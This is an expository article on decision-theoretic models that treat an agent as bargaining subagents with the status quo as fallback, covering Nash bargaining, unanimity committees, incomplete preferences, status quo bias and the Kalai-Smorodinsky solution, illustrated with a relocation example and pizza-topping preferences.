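# Internal bargaining with the status quo as the fallback: how an agent made of subagents compromises or stays put

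## An agent modelled as several bargainers

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In the usual model, the agent has one set of preferences and picks whatever it prefers most. Internal bargaining is an alternative model for agents whose values conflict. It treats the agent as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function and sometimes its own beliefs, who must agree on what the whole agent does. If they cannot agree, the agent gets a fallback outcome, which in many versions of the model is the state it was already in. The fallback determines which changes each subagent will accept, and therefore whether the agent finds a compromise or stays where it is.

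### One person, two aims

Marta has lived in a middling town for ten years. She cares about her career, which would do best in the capital, and about her ageing parents, who live in a village in the opposite direction. She has considered both moves many times, but concern for her parents stops her from choosing the capital and concern for her career stops her from choosing the village, so she stays where she is.

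Different aims create this kind of conflict only when a person can't satisfy them all. In a lecture on the Tanner Lectures site (2024), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people like different foods at breakfast and dinner, and that someone can be a warrior by day and a romantic at night, without any conflict. Marta's aims do conflict, because she can only live in one place.

The model splits her into a career subagent and a family subagent. Each has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the subagent prefers. The function also assigns numbers to lotteries, in which chance decides the outcome with stated probabilities. *The Bargaining Problem* (John Nash, 1950) gives the example of a Mr. Smith who knows that a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. Under Nash's assumptions about consistent preferences, a lottery's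 utility is its expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. A lottery with equal chances of utility 10 and utility 0 therefore has a utility of 5.

With some invented numbers, Marta's options look like this:

| Option | Career utility | Family utility | Career gain over staying | Family gain over staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the town | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
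| Move to the capital | 10 | 0 | +6 | −4 |
| Move to the village | 0 | 10 | −4 | +6 |
| Toss a coin between capital and village | 5 | 5 | +1 | +1 |
| Move to a city halfway | 7 | 6 | +3 | +2 |

The two utility columns do not share a scale. Multiplying all of a subagent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves its preferences unchanged, including those over lotteries. So the 10 under career and the 10 under family do not mean that Marta cares equally about both. Every comparison that follows is between numbers in the same column. Nash used the same freedom to set the utility of failing to agree at zero for both bargainers, as in the two columns of gains.

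A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one subagent better off and none worse off. Moving to the capital is not one, since the family subagent drops from 4 to 0, and moving to the village is not one because the other subagent loses out. The coin toss is a Pareto improvement on staying if we count expected gains, although one subagent will be worse off once the coin has landed and would have refused that result if it had been offered for certain. Özgür Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who disagree about whether to go to the park or the movies and can toss a coin or let Sunday's weather decide.

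Both subagents prefer the halfway city to the coin toss. No option in the table, and no lottery over those options, is better than the halfway city for both, so it lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible. The capital and the village also lie on the frontier, because an outcome can heavily favour one subagent and still leave no way for either to gain without the other losing.

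The disagreement point rules out the lopsided outcomes. It lists the utility each subagent gets if there is no agreement, which for Marta is (4, 4), the utilities of staying. Kıbrıs notes that any agreement needs everyone's consent, whereas a single bargainer can bring about disagreement by refusing. Each subagent therefore has to expect at least 4 from a deal, a requirement known as the participation constraint. This leaves a stretch of the frontier on either side of the halfway city. At one end is a lottery with two chances in three of the halfway city and one in three of the capital, worth 8 to the career subagent and exactly 4 to the family subagent. At the other end, the career subagent gets 4 and the family subagent about 7.7. The subagents bargain over which point in that stretch to choose, and Nash's solution is the point where the product of their two gains over the disagreement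 point is largest.

Marta stays in the town because her subagents have not agreed on any change. Remaining in the current state for this reason is called inertia. If the capital and the village were the only alternatives, and she could not commit herself to a coin toss, she would not give up anything that both subagents wanted by staying. But the halfway city is also available, and both subagents prefer it to the town, so staying is wasteful.

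### Three things called the status quo

If Marta decides nothing, she stays. In her case, staying means three things at once: her present state persists, she takes no new action, and she carries on with her present routine. Writers on bargaining use "status quo" for any of these, but the three no longer coincide once the world changes by itself.

Suppose a pan of oil catches fire in Marta's kitchen. To preserve the present state, in which her house is standing, she has to act, for example by smothering the flames or ringing the fire brigade. If she does nothing, the house burns down. Continuing her present policy could lead to either outcome. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible sequence of observations, so it can cover events that have never occurred. If Marta's policy includes ringing the fire brigade when she sees flames, continuing it saves the house,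 but if her policy is to leave for work at eight whatever happens, the house burns down.

Cases like this turn up in the philosophy of moral uncertainty, which asks what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is true. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a mining disaster in which a bystander who does nothing lets two shafts partly flood, and ten miners die. It also describes the reverse case, in which a donor called Jane is torn between a theory on which extra births are good and one on which they are bad. She splits her savings equally between a fertility charity and a contraception charity. The effects cancel, so she spends all her savings and leaves the world as it was.

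The main example in Kıbrıs's survey distinguishes a policy from a state of affairs. The European Union and a country that hopes to join it are negotiating over the tariff that the country charges on European imports. If the talks fail, the old tariff policy continues, but the state of affairs changes because the country is no longer a candidate for membership.

The outcome can depend on which of these is the fallback. Suppose the fire has destroyed Marta's house, and life in the town is now worth only 2 to the career subagent and 0 to the family subagent. The capital is still worth 10 and 0. The family subagent no longer loses anything if she moves there, so it has no reason to refuse. Marta can now leave because staying got worse, although her values and the rule of mutual consent have not changed.

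Taking the preserved state as the fallback in a changing world also relies on a hidden assumption that the agent will act to preserve that state without waiting for its subagents to agree. If there is a fire, for example, the agent must put it out without their consent. If the fallback is doing nothing, fighting the fire is one more proposal that needs their consent. They would presumably give it in this case, but they might disagree about other fires. It is safest to use "status quo" for the state that persists and "default action" for whatever the agent does when its subagents fail to agree, which may or may not preserve that state.

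Real negotiators can usually look up their fallback or at least guess it, but the fallback is less clear when the bargaining happens inside one head. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, model an undecided person's moral theories as the bargainers, and they concede that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. Their candidates include doing nothing, a lottery that hands the whole decision to one theory, with each theory's chance equal to the person's confidence in it, and giving every theory the worst result it could get from the available options. Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer a fallback in which each theory controls a share of the person's money. Someone with 60 per cent confidence in a theory that favours deworming pills and 40 per cent in one that favours soup kitchens would, if the theories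 reached no deal, give 60 per cent to the pills and 40 per cent to the kitchens. Such an agent never gets stuck as Marta does, because it acts even when its theories fail to agree.

### Threats and outside options

A threat is a fallback that one side picks because it would hurt the other. Nash's 1950 paper excludes threats by assuming that nothing one bargainer does without the other's consent can affect the other's well-being. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to situations where threats play a role. *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem* (Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator, 1977) lets the final allocation depend on both the status quo and a separate threat point, but this yields a whole class of solutions instead of one simple formula.

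Suppose Marta's family subagent could make her so miserable with guilt in the town that the value of staying fell from 4 to 1 for the career subagent and from 4 to 3 for the family subagent. If the career subagent believed this would happen, it would accept any deal worth more than 1 to it, instead of requiring more than 4. The family subagent would thus worsen its own fallback to get a better deal. This could not happen if the fallback were simply the present state.

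An outside option is what a party can get by leaving the negotiation. Someone selling the house she lives in has the use of it while the talks continue, but she could also break them off and sell to another buyer, whose price is her outside option. Economists had often used outside options as the disagreement point in Nash's theory, a practice that Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) called naive in *An outside option experiment*. They analysed the bargaining as a strategic game and predicted that an outside option does not affect the final deal unless a bargainer would really take it. In their experiment, this prediction did well against the conventional one.

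Marta's subagents, such as her interest in her career, cannot leave her for another person. The outside options of labour and housing markets therefore have no obvious counterpart inside a single agent, but deadlines do. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compared two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one they want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might break down. As these pressures become very small, both models approach Nash's solution, but with different disagreement points. The disagreement point is roughly what the parties get while the talks go on in the first model, and what they get after the talks collapse in the second. If Marta can delay indefinitely, her fallback is life in the town as it now is. If she is worried that both moves may fall through while she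 delays, her fallback is the life she would have afterwards, which could be rather different.

### Where the model comes from

Nash's 1950 paper was about bargaining between separate parties, such as two trading nations or an employer and a union. He assumed that both parties were highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed of each other's tastes. The economist John Harsanyi examined Nash's theory and its rivals in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (1956). The main alternative to bargaining is to maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and Harsanyi also proved a theorem that gives conditions under which a group's objective must take this form. A weighted sum has no disagreement point, so an agent that maximises one does not favour the status quo as such.

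Economists working on self-control moved from conflicts between people to conflicts within one person. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, described smokers who carry no cigarettes of their own and dieters who have had their jaws wired shut. He wrote that such people behave like two people in "a continual contest for control", in which the wayward one needs only occasional control to spoil the other's plans. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) opens with the passage of the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus learns that he must have himself tied up if he wants to hear the Sirens and live. These conflicts do not fit Nash's 1950 setup, because the self who wants tobacco can light up without the other's consent. A model in which each subagent holds a veto suits Marta much better than it suits the smoker, because she cannot move house in a moment of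 weakness.

Later economists applied bargaining theory proper to a single chooser. In *Reason-based choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2012) model a person's choice as the deal that two conflicting selves would strike. They use this model to explain the compromise effect, people's tendency to pick the middle option of a set, and the attraction effect, their tendency to pick an option that is clearly better than some other option on offer.

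The discussion in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, dates largely from John Wentworth's 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*. It argues that an agent can refuse to trade either of two pizza toppings for the other without being irrational, and that such an agent is well described as a committee whose members must all consent to a trade. *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 essay by Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that such agents will tend to make contracts or commitments that remove the gaps in their preferences.

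### Summary of behaviour or account of the mechanism

Saying that Marta consists of two bargainers could mean that something in her brain corresponds to each of them, and that some process between the two produces her decisions. Or it could mean only that she chooses as two such bargainers would, whatever goes on inside her.

*Why Subagents?* argues for the weaker of these claims and speculates about the stronger one. A reader objected in the comments that people who talk about subagents in the mind mean something more substantial than a pattern of preferences, and worried that a model able to represent everything would explain nothing. The reply was that the model rules out agents that go in circles, paying to swap A for B, B for C and C for A again. The reply treated whether the brain is actually built out of subagents as a separate question, but offered the conjecture that evolution would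 rarely produce subagent-like behaviour without subagent-like architecture, because small changes to any other kind of design would usually make it waste resources. This conjecture gives a reason to look for subagents in the brain, but it is not evidence that anyone has found them.

In the discussion-paper version of their work, de Clippel and Eliaz give conditions on a person's observed choices under which the two-selves account fits. They also work out how much those choices alone reveal about what each self prefers.

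The philosophers of moral uncertainty claim less about psychology than either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the talk of theories bargaining "only metaphorical", and the abstract of the journal version, by Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), describes a person deciding "as if" different internal parts were bargaining. They ask what such a person ought to do. Kıbrıs makes the same distinction for bargaining theory in general, where one can read a rule as a prediction of what negotiators will do or as an arbitrator's advice. A wasteful outcome is a problem on both readings. If the rule is a prediction, one has to explain why rational parties stopped short of a deal that would have helped them all, and if it is advice, it is bad advice because following it means forgoing such a deal.

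Marta's ten years in the town do little to settle whether she is made of two bargainers. She may have stayed because she knew too little about the capital to judge, or because she never thought the matter through. An agent with one utility function and a strong dislike of moving would also have stayed. Showing that she has two bargainers in her would take other evidence, such as something in her brain that a researcher could alter to weaken one aim without changing the other.

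## Committees that need unanimity

If each of Marta's subagents can block a move, she is a unanimity committee, a group of subagents that changes state only if no member loses by it. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* uses such committees to answer the standard argument, based on coherence theorems, that an agent either acts as if it maximised a utility function or throws away resources. The essay describes an agent that supposedly does neither.

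### Two toppings, two vetoes

The agent chooses among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to either one alone. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. No utility function over the four pizzas fits this behaviour. If one of these two pizzas had higher utility, the agent would trade the other for it, and if their utilities were equal, it would be willing to swap either way.

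Preferences like these are incomplete: they leave some pairs of options unranked without treating the two as equally good. One could still assign numbers to the options, but more than one order would fit. The order (cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both toppings) agrees with every preference the agent has, and so does the order with pepperoni and mushroom reversed. According to the essay, the problem with this method is that it treats the missing preference as a fact nobody has discovered yet, when the agent may have a real preference for staying where it is.

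A committee of two reproduces the behaviour exactly:

| Pizza | Pepperoni subagent | Mushroom subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Switching from cheese to pepperoni leaves the mushroom subagent no worse off, so the committee agrees. Switching from pepperoni to mushroom lowers the pepperoni subagent's utility from 1 to 0, so it objects, and the mushroom subagent objects to the reverse. Nobody can make this agent pay for a series of trades that leads back to where it started, which economists call a money pump.

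The committee can still miss a guaranteed gain. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* considers two trades: swapping one mushroom for a pepper, and swapping a pepper for two mushrooms. An agent that accepts both ends up with an extra mushroom. A committee with one subagent for each vegetable would refuse both trades if they came separately. It never ends up worse off than it started, but it forgoes the extra mushroom. Wentworth later came to think that subagents would make contracts to avoid such losses.

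### Adding a small bonus

An agent that was indifferent between the toppings might also keep the pizza it had, but a small bonus distinguishes it from the committee. Suppose a penny is worth 0.01 to each subagent, and someone offers pepperoni plus a penny in exchange for the agent's mushroom pizza. An indifferent agent accepts, because it values the pizzas equally and gains a penny. The committee refuses, because the pepperoni subagent would gain 1.01 but the mushroom subagent would lose 0.99. It also refuses mushroom plus a penny when it has pepperoni. It would accept a penny for nothing, so it isn't ignoring the money. In *Economics without Preferences*, Michael Mandler makes the general point that if an agent can't compare two options, improving one need not make it better than the other, and he applies this to consumer choice.

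If the bonus is as large as 100 pennies, the mushroom subagent breaks even on the swap and drops its objection. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler, 2025) describes people who regard several utility functions as reasonable and will therefore give up a unit of one good only for a large amount of another. If the mushroom subagent cared only about mushrooms, no amount of money would be enough.

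A test of whether an agent can compare two pizzas has to start from each pizza in turn. The economist Truman Bewley raises a related difficulty for anyone who equates preference with choice (Bewley (2002), *Knightian decision theory. Part I*). A person who picks one option over another either will or won't take a small bribe to reverse the choice. Taking the bribe looks like indifference and refusing it looks like a strict preference, so neither response identifies options that the person can't compare. An agent that refuses to give up mushroom for pepperoni plus a penny could simply like mushroom better. That explanation fails only if the same agent, when holding pepperoni, also refuses to switch to mushroom plus a penny.

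Behavioural economists usually explain such pairs of refusals by assuming that a person's preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several different agents, so nobody can judge whether a decision made the person better off. Incomplete preferences that never change can explain the same refusals and make them consistent with self-interest, so there is no reason to expect people to grow out of refusing.

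An agent that refuses a bribe in both directions may have incomplete preferences, or it may have a single utility function and lose a fixed amount of utility, worth more than a penny to it, whenever it switches. A reader of Wentworth's essay suggested a similar agent, which wants the pizza in front of it to stay the same from one moment to the next. One could distinguish a committee from an agent with a fixed switching loss by offering each a slightly better pepperoni pizza for the one it has. The committee accepts because no member is worse off, while the other agent keeps its old pizza if its switching loss is large enough.

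### Why stay?

In the pizza example, staying put is what it means to lack a preference. Bewley, in a paper first circulated in 1986, treated staying put as a separate assumption that needed a defence. He studied what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where people don't know the probabilities of the outcomes. Bewley dropped the usual assumption that a person can rank every pair of gambles. He showed that a person who meets the remaining assumptions has a set of probabilities in mind, and prefers one gamble to another only if its expected utility is higher under every probability in the set. He then added the inertia assumption, that a person leaves the status quo only for an alternative she prefers to it.

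Suppose a person thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is between 40 and 60 per cent, and a ticket pays one unit of utility if it rains. She would buy the ticket for less than 0.40 and sell it for more than 0.60. At prices in between, she neither buys nor sells, so cutting the price from 0.50 to 0.49 makes no difference. Each probability in her range acts as a subagent, with its own belief but the same utility function as the others. Two people like this can disagree about the weather without betting on it if their ranges overlap. Bewley thought this might explain why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other outside casinos and racetracks.

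He considered it equally rational to keep the status quo or to choose something incomparable with it. But an agent that chose incomparable options haphazardly could lose money. It might trade mushroom plus a penny for pepperoni, since it ranks neither above the other, and then trade pepperoni for plain mushroom, ending up a penny poorer. An agent with inertia moves only when every subagent approves, so a series of moves can't leave it with something worse than it had at the start. Mandler defends the status quo on similar grounds, arguing that arbitrary choices between options that people can't rank endanger the goals they are sure about. He mentions that people can also be careful by choosing the plan with the least bad worst case.

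In Bewley's theory, the status quo is usually a plan, so rejecting a new option means carrying on as planned. This can work out badly when the option comes as a surprise. In his example, a person will later earn either 3 or 5 units of income, and she puts the chance of the lower figure between one in six and one in three. She borrows 2 units to spend now. Then someone unexpectedly offers her insurance that pays her 2 units if her income is low and charges her 1 unit if it is high. She declines because the insurance would leave her slightly worse off if the chance of low income were only one in six. But if she had allowed for the offer beforehand, she could have planned to borrow slightly more and to buy some insurance if it became available. That plan is better under every probability in her range, however unlikely the offer was.

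### How many subagents?

The pizza committee is a special case of a general result in *Why Subagents?*. Preferences are acyclic if no chain of improvements leads back to its starting point, and a committee whose members each have a veto can reproduce any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. The smallest number of subagents needed is called the order dimension. Each subagent can be pictured as an axis in space, where the agent prefers a new option to its current one only if the move doesn't lower its position on any axis. An agent that ranks every option needs one subagent, and the pizza agent needs two. With ten toppings that the agent values independently and won't trade for one another, there are 1,024 possible pizzas, but ten subagents are enough. If there are infinitely many options, the agent may need infinitely many subagents.

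A reader worried that an agent could need more subagents than there are atoms in the world. The number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of atoms, so this could happen unless the number of subagents grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states, as it does in the toppings example.

Preferences that need a large committee are easy to construct. One example uses only twenty of the 1,024 pizzas, the ten with a single topping and the ten missing a single topping. The agent won't swap a ham pizza for the one with everything except ham, so some subagent must rank the ham pizza higher. Some subagent must also rank the olive pizza above the one with everything except olives. The same subagent can't do both. It would rank ham above everything-but-ham, which has olives on it and so can't rank below olive. It would also rank olive above everything-but-olives,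 which has ham on it and so can't rank below ham. Ham would then rank above itself. The same argument applies to any two toppings, so each topping needs its own subagent, and these twenty pizzas need a committee of ten. If an agent's preferences over states of the world followed this pattern, its committee would have half as many members as there are states.

In reply, a commenter guessed that human preferences are not arbitrary orderings, because people care about a limited number of features of the world, mostly the ones they use to predict it, and care little about tiny changes. This is plausible, and it would cut the number of subagents enormously, but nobody in the discussion estimated the order dimension of a real person's preferences.

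### Preferences that depend on the route

Incomplete preferences also help describe agents whose choices depend on how they got where they are. In the essay's example, a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, DC, but prefers Boston to New York if she has just come from Philadelphia. Her choices would look contradictory to someone who recorded only the cities. The essay's solution is to split New York into two states, "New York from DC" and "New York from Philadelphia". The difference between them is a hidden state, an internal variable that affects her later choices but that an observer can't see. She can't travel from one version of New York to the other, so she never has to rank them, and the preferences that remain are acyclic.

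Splitting states makes it easier for an agent to count as consistent. An agent that keeps paying to go round the same cycle forever still fails the test. But if it pays for a thousand laps, notices the cycle and stops, its later preferences depend on how many laps it has done. Splitting the states by the number of laps then removes the cycle. When a reader asked about agents that detect their own cycles, the reply confirmed that a committee can represent them, because the detector's state changes even if everything visible repeats. An agent can therefore waste a lot and still have acyclic preferences in this sense.

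Wentworth's main example of a hidden state is the distribution of wealth in a market. In the dialogue about peppers and mushrooms, a trader named Alice values a one per cent increase in her peppers twice as much as a one per cent increase in her mushrooms. Suppose Bob has the opposite tastes, and the market holds equal numbers of peppers and mushrooms. The market will give up almost two mushrooms for another pepper if Alice owns nearly everything, but little more than half a mushroom if Bob does. It will therefore accept an outsider's offer of one pepper for one mushroom in the first case and refuse it in the second, although its total stock is the same. No utility function over the total stock can describe both responses.

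The market behaves like a unanimity committee because every trader can refuse a trade that makes him worse off. It accepts an outside offer if the traders can divide the proceeds so that none of them loses. The traders never agree merely to redistribute their wealth, because someone would lose, so the market has no preference between one distribution and another. According to the essay, economists call the absence of a single utility function the nonexistence of a representative agent. One commenter searched the economics literature for a proof as general as the essay's claim and found only a result that ruled out utility functions of a restricted form. The Alice and Bob example shows that a market can lack a utility function over its total holdings, but the broader claim rests on an informal argument.

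### The veto does most of the work

Another reader kept the two pizza subagents but changed the rules. If either subagent can retaliate by removing the topping it doesn't care about, an agent that starts with pepperoni or mushroom ends up with plain cheese, and an agent that starts with both toppings keeps them. If only the mushroom subagent can retaliate, the agent ranks all four pizzas from worst to best as pepperoni, cheese, mushroom and both toppings, so a single utility function describes it. If a subagent becomes weak whenever it gets its way, the agent can alternate between pepperoni and mushroom forever. The reader concluded that the original behaviour came from requiring unanimity, not from having subagents.

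The reply agreed that the way the subagents interact matters most. It defended the veto by pointing out that some systems, such as markets, act like unanimity committees without looking like them. It suggested that a subagent in a person may usually have a veto over decisions that directly affect what it cares about, which would fit people's refusal to trade one sacred value for another. A further comment put this more loosely, saying that the mind doesn't have to hold a unanimous vote as long as some subagents are strong enough to block a particular decision.

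With this concession, the essay shows only that a committee with vetoes can reproduce an agent's preferences if they are acyclic, not that an agent with conflicting parts will have acyclic preferences. Schelling's smokers, for example, have conflicting parts, but none of those parts has a veto.

### When the agent has neither option

An agent that has neither option can't settle the choice by keeping what it has. A reader asked what the pizza agent would do if it could choose freely between pepperoni and mushroom. If it took pepperoni, but would have refused to swap mushroom for pepperoni, its choice would depend on how the offer was presented. The reader also asked how close the agent has to get to a mushroom pizza before it counts as having one.

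The reply was that the preferences do leave this choice open and that the agent's internal structure must settle it. The same problem arises in markets. If a buyer offers $5,000 for five Apple shares, many combinations of traders could supply the shares and divide the money. Economists narrow the possibilities with extra assumptions, such as a single price for everyone. In realistic cases, according to the reply, the open choices are usually between hidden states, so outsiders see their effects only later. The two pizzas are visible to outsiders from the start, though the point may hold for markets. If the agent starts with cheese, it will accept whichever topping it is offered first and then refuse to exchange it for the other, so the order of the offers determines what it eats.

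An agent could also put off choosing. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) proposes a model with incomplete preferences that covers both deferral and status quo bias.

The economists Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok model an agent that has several criteria, each with its own utility function. If the agent has a status quo, it first discards every option that is worse than the status quo on any criterion, then picks the remaining option with the largest sum of utilities. If it has no status quo, it picks the option with the largest sum. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, set out the theory, which allows for status quo bias and includes the standard theory of choice as a special case. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, reach an equivalent model for finite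 sets of options from simpler assumptions.

Suppose pepperoni scores 3 on the pepperoni criterion, mushroom scores 2 on the mushroom criterion, and each scores 0 on the other criterion. Given a free choice, the agent takes pepperoni. If it already has mushroom, it keeps the mushroom, because switching would lower the score on the mushroom criterion from 2 to 0. The agent's choice depends on what it already has, but it follows a fixed rule.

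Masatlioglu and Ok derive the rule from assumptions about observable choices. One is that choices made with the same status quo are consistent with one another. Another is that if the agent would choose an option when something else is the status quo, it would choose only that option when that option is the status quo. They also assume that a bad enough status quo has no influence on the choice. For example, someone whose only alternative to two job offers is homelessness would then choose between the jobs as if she had no default. They admit that this last assumption can fail. A person who is certain to leave her job in New York may still compare offers from Boston and San Diego with her life in New York.

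*Why Subagents?* says that Wentworth's committee has no hidden preference between pepperoni and mushroom. The agent in Masatlioglu and Ok's model has a complete ranking, given by the sum, but its status quo can prevent it from acting on that ranking. We can't tell the two apart by their refusals to swap, but we sometimes can by giving them a free choice, since an agent that follows the sum will take pepperoni every time. The sum also determines which topping an agent that starts with cheese will accept when both are on offer and neither subagent objects. Another way to choose among changes that all the subagents would accept is to maximise the product of their gains, as Nash proposed.

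## Nash bargaining and Harsanyi's weighted sum

Vetoes rule out some changes but don't determine which of the rest to make. Marta's two subagents would both accept any point on a stretch of the frontier around the halfway city. A bargaining solution is a rule for picking one point from such a stretch. Nash's rule picks the point with the largest product of the subagents' gains over staying. That point is the halfway city, where the gains are 3 and 2 and their product is 6. The coin toss between the capital and the village has a product of only 1.

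A continuous range of options makes it easier to see how the choice moves when the status quo changes. Suppose Marta could live anywhere along a road from the village to the capital, and the utilities of these places form a quarter circle of radius 10, so the squares of the career utility and the family utility always add up to 100. Writing the career utility first, the capital is (10, 0) and the village is (0, 10). If staying in the town is worth (0, 0), Nash's solution is the middle of the arc, about (7.07, 7.07). If staying is worth (6, 0), perhaps because Marta has a decent job there, the solution is about (8.73, 4.88). The places on the road are worth the same as before, but the family subagent ends up more than 2 units worse off because the career subagent now has less to lose if the talks fail.

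### Four conditions and a product

Nash started from conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the record of a Nobel seminar, give four:

- Changing the scale of either utility function, by adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number, doesn't change the agreement.
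- No feasible alternative is better for both bargainers.
- Removing options that the bargainers would not have chosen anyway doesn't change the agreement. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Bargainers in exactly matching positions gain equally.

Let u₁ and u₂ be the two subagents' utilities, and d₁ and d₂ their utilities at the disagreement point. Among the feasible points that leave neither subagent below its fallback, the rule picks the one that maximises

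(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

The proof starts with the point that has the largest product and uses units that make both gains there equal to 1. When staying is worth (6, 0), the units are 2.73 for career gains and 4.88 for family gains. In these units, no feasible point has gains that add up to more than 2, because otherwise some lottery between that point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible points therefore fit inside a large square that treats the two subagents alike and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If every point in the square were feasible, symmetry and efficiency would leave only (1, 1). The feasible points are part of the square and include (1, 1), so by the independence condition (1, 1) is the solution for them too.

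The scale condition makes the rule usable inside one head, where there is no common unit for career and family. Doubling all the career utilities doubles every product and leaves the winner unchanged. Symmetry is harder to defend for subagents. Nash meant it to express equal skill at bargaining, but one of a person's aims may simply have more influence than another. Without symmetry, the solution maximises a product in which each gain has its own exponent. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, write it as

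(u₁ − d₁)^γ₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^γ₂,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive numbers that stand for bargaining power. If staying is worth (0, 0) and the career subagent has twice the power of the family subagent, Marta ends up at about (8.16, 5.77).

Someone who saw only where she moved could not tell whether the career subagent had more bargaining power or a better fallback. If staying is worth nothing to either subagent and the career subagent has 3.2 times the power, she ends up at (8.73, 4.88). She ends up at the same point if the two have equal power and staying is worth (6, 0).

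### How the status quo sets the weights

The product of the gains is largest where the sum of their logarithms is largest. Raising a subagent's utility by a tiny amount raises the logarithm of its gain by that amount divided by the gain. At Nash's solution, no small move along the frontier can increase the total, and because the feasible set is convex, the same point also maximises the weighted sum

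w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, with w₁ = 1/(u₁ − d₁) and w₂ = 1/(u₂ − d₂),

where the weights are fixed at their values at the solution. With unequal power, the numerators are γ₁ and γ₂ instead of 1.

When staying is worth (6, 0), the gains are 2.73 and 4.88, so the weights are about 0.37 and 0.20. A unit of career utility then counts for about 1.79 times as much as a unit of family utility. When staying is worth (0, 0), the two weights are equal. The better a subagent's fallback, the less it gains from the deal, and the more each extra unit for it counts. Nobody can use these weights to find the solution, because calculating them requires knowing the gains first.

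Nash illustrated his rule with Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so a unit of Jack's utility counts for as much as 2.4 units of Bill's. Bill gives up the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, because Jack's 1 counts as 2.4. He keeps his box, which is worth 4 to him and 1 to Jack. Maximizing the unweighted sum of utilities would leave the ball with Bill, but that result would depend on the utility scales, which Nash says are arbitrary.

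Because the fallback affects the weights, each subagent would benefit from changing it. Suppose staying is worth (6, 3), so that Nash's solution is about (8.09, 5.88). If the career subagent could cut the family subagent's fallback from 3 to 0, its utility would rise to 8.73 even though its own fallback stayed at 6. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, objects to a related rule because it rewards threats. Under that rule, if one party can do something that it doesn't care about but the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500 for not doing it.

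Diffractor suggests a fallback in which each party does what would be best for it if the talks failed, given what the other does. Many fallbacks fit this, and the essay has no principled way to choose among them. A commenter objected that a party free to choose its policy in advance might do well to commit to the threat after all. In the game of chicken, for example, where two drivers head towards each other, a driver who is certain to go straight makes the other swerve.

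With three or more subagents, some of them might also make a deal that leaves out the others. Vohra and Ray find that such a group's threat affects the outcome differently from an individual fallback. Suppose three subagents divide 12 units and get nothing if they disagree. Nash's rule gives each of them 4. If one had an individual fallback of 3, the rule would set those 3 units aside and divide the remaining 9 equally, giving that subagent 6. But if two of them could get 3 each by acting together, nothing would change, because both already get 4. If they could get 5 each, one of the pair would get 5, while the other member and the third subagent would get 3.5 each. In a unanimity committee, no such group can act because the subagent left out would veto the deal.

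### Equal shares of the best case

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived another rule from a different set of four axioms. Their rule gives both subagents the same fraction of their largest possible gains. A subagent's largest possible gain is the most it could gain over its fallback while the other subagent still gets its own fallback.

When staying is worth (6, 0), the career subagent could get at most 10, a gain of 4. The family subagent could get at most 8, since anything higher would push the career subagent below 6. The frontier point that gives each subagent the same fraction of its maximum gain, about 64 per cent, is roughly (8.57, 5.15). This is slightly better for the family subagent than Nash's solution. When staying is worth (0, 0), both rules give (7.07, 7.07).

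Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's independence condition with a monotonicity condition. Roughly, if new options let one subagent do better at every level of the other's utility, it should not end up with less. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose staying is worth (0, 0) and the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 10) to (7.5, 7.5), then to (10, 0). Nash's solution is (7.5, 7.5). Then a new railway makes it easier to visit the village, and the frontier becomes a straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 7). The family subagent can now get more at every level of career utility above zero, but Nash's solution moves to (10, 7), so its utility falls from 7.5 to 7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each subagent about 7.7.

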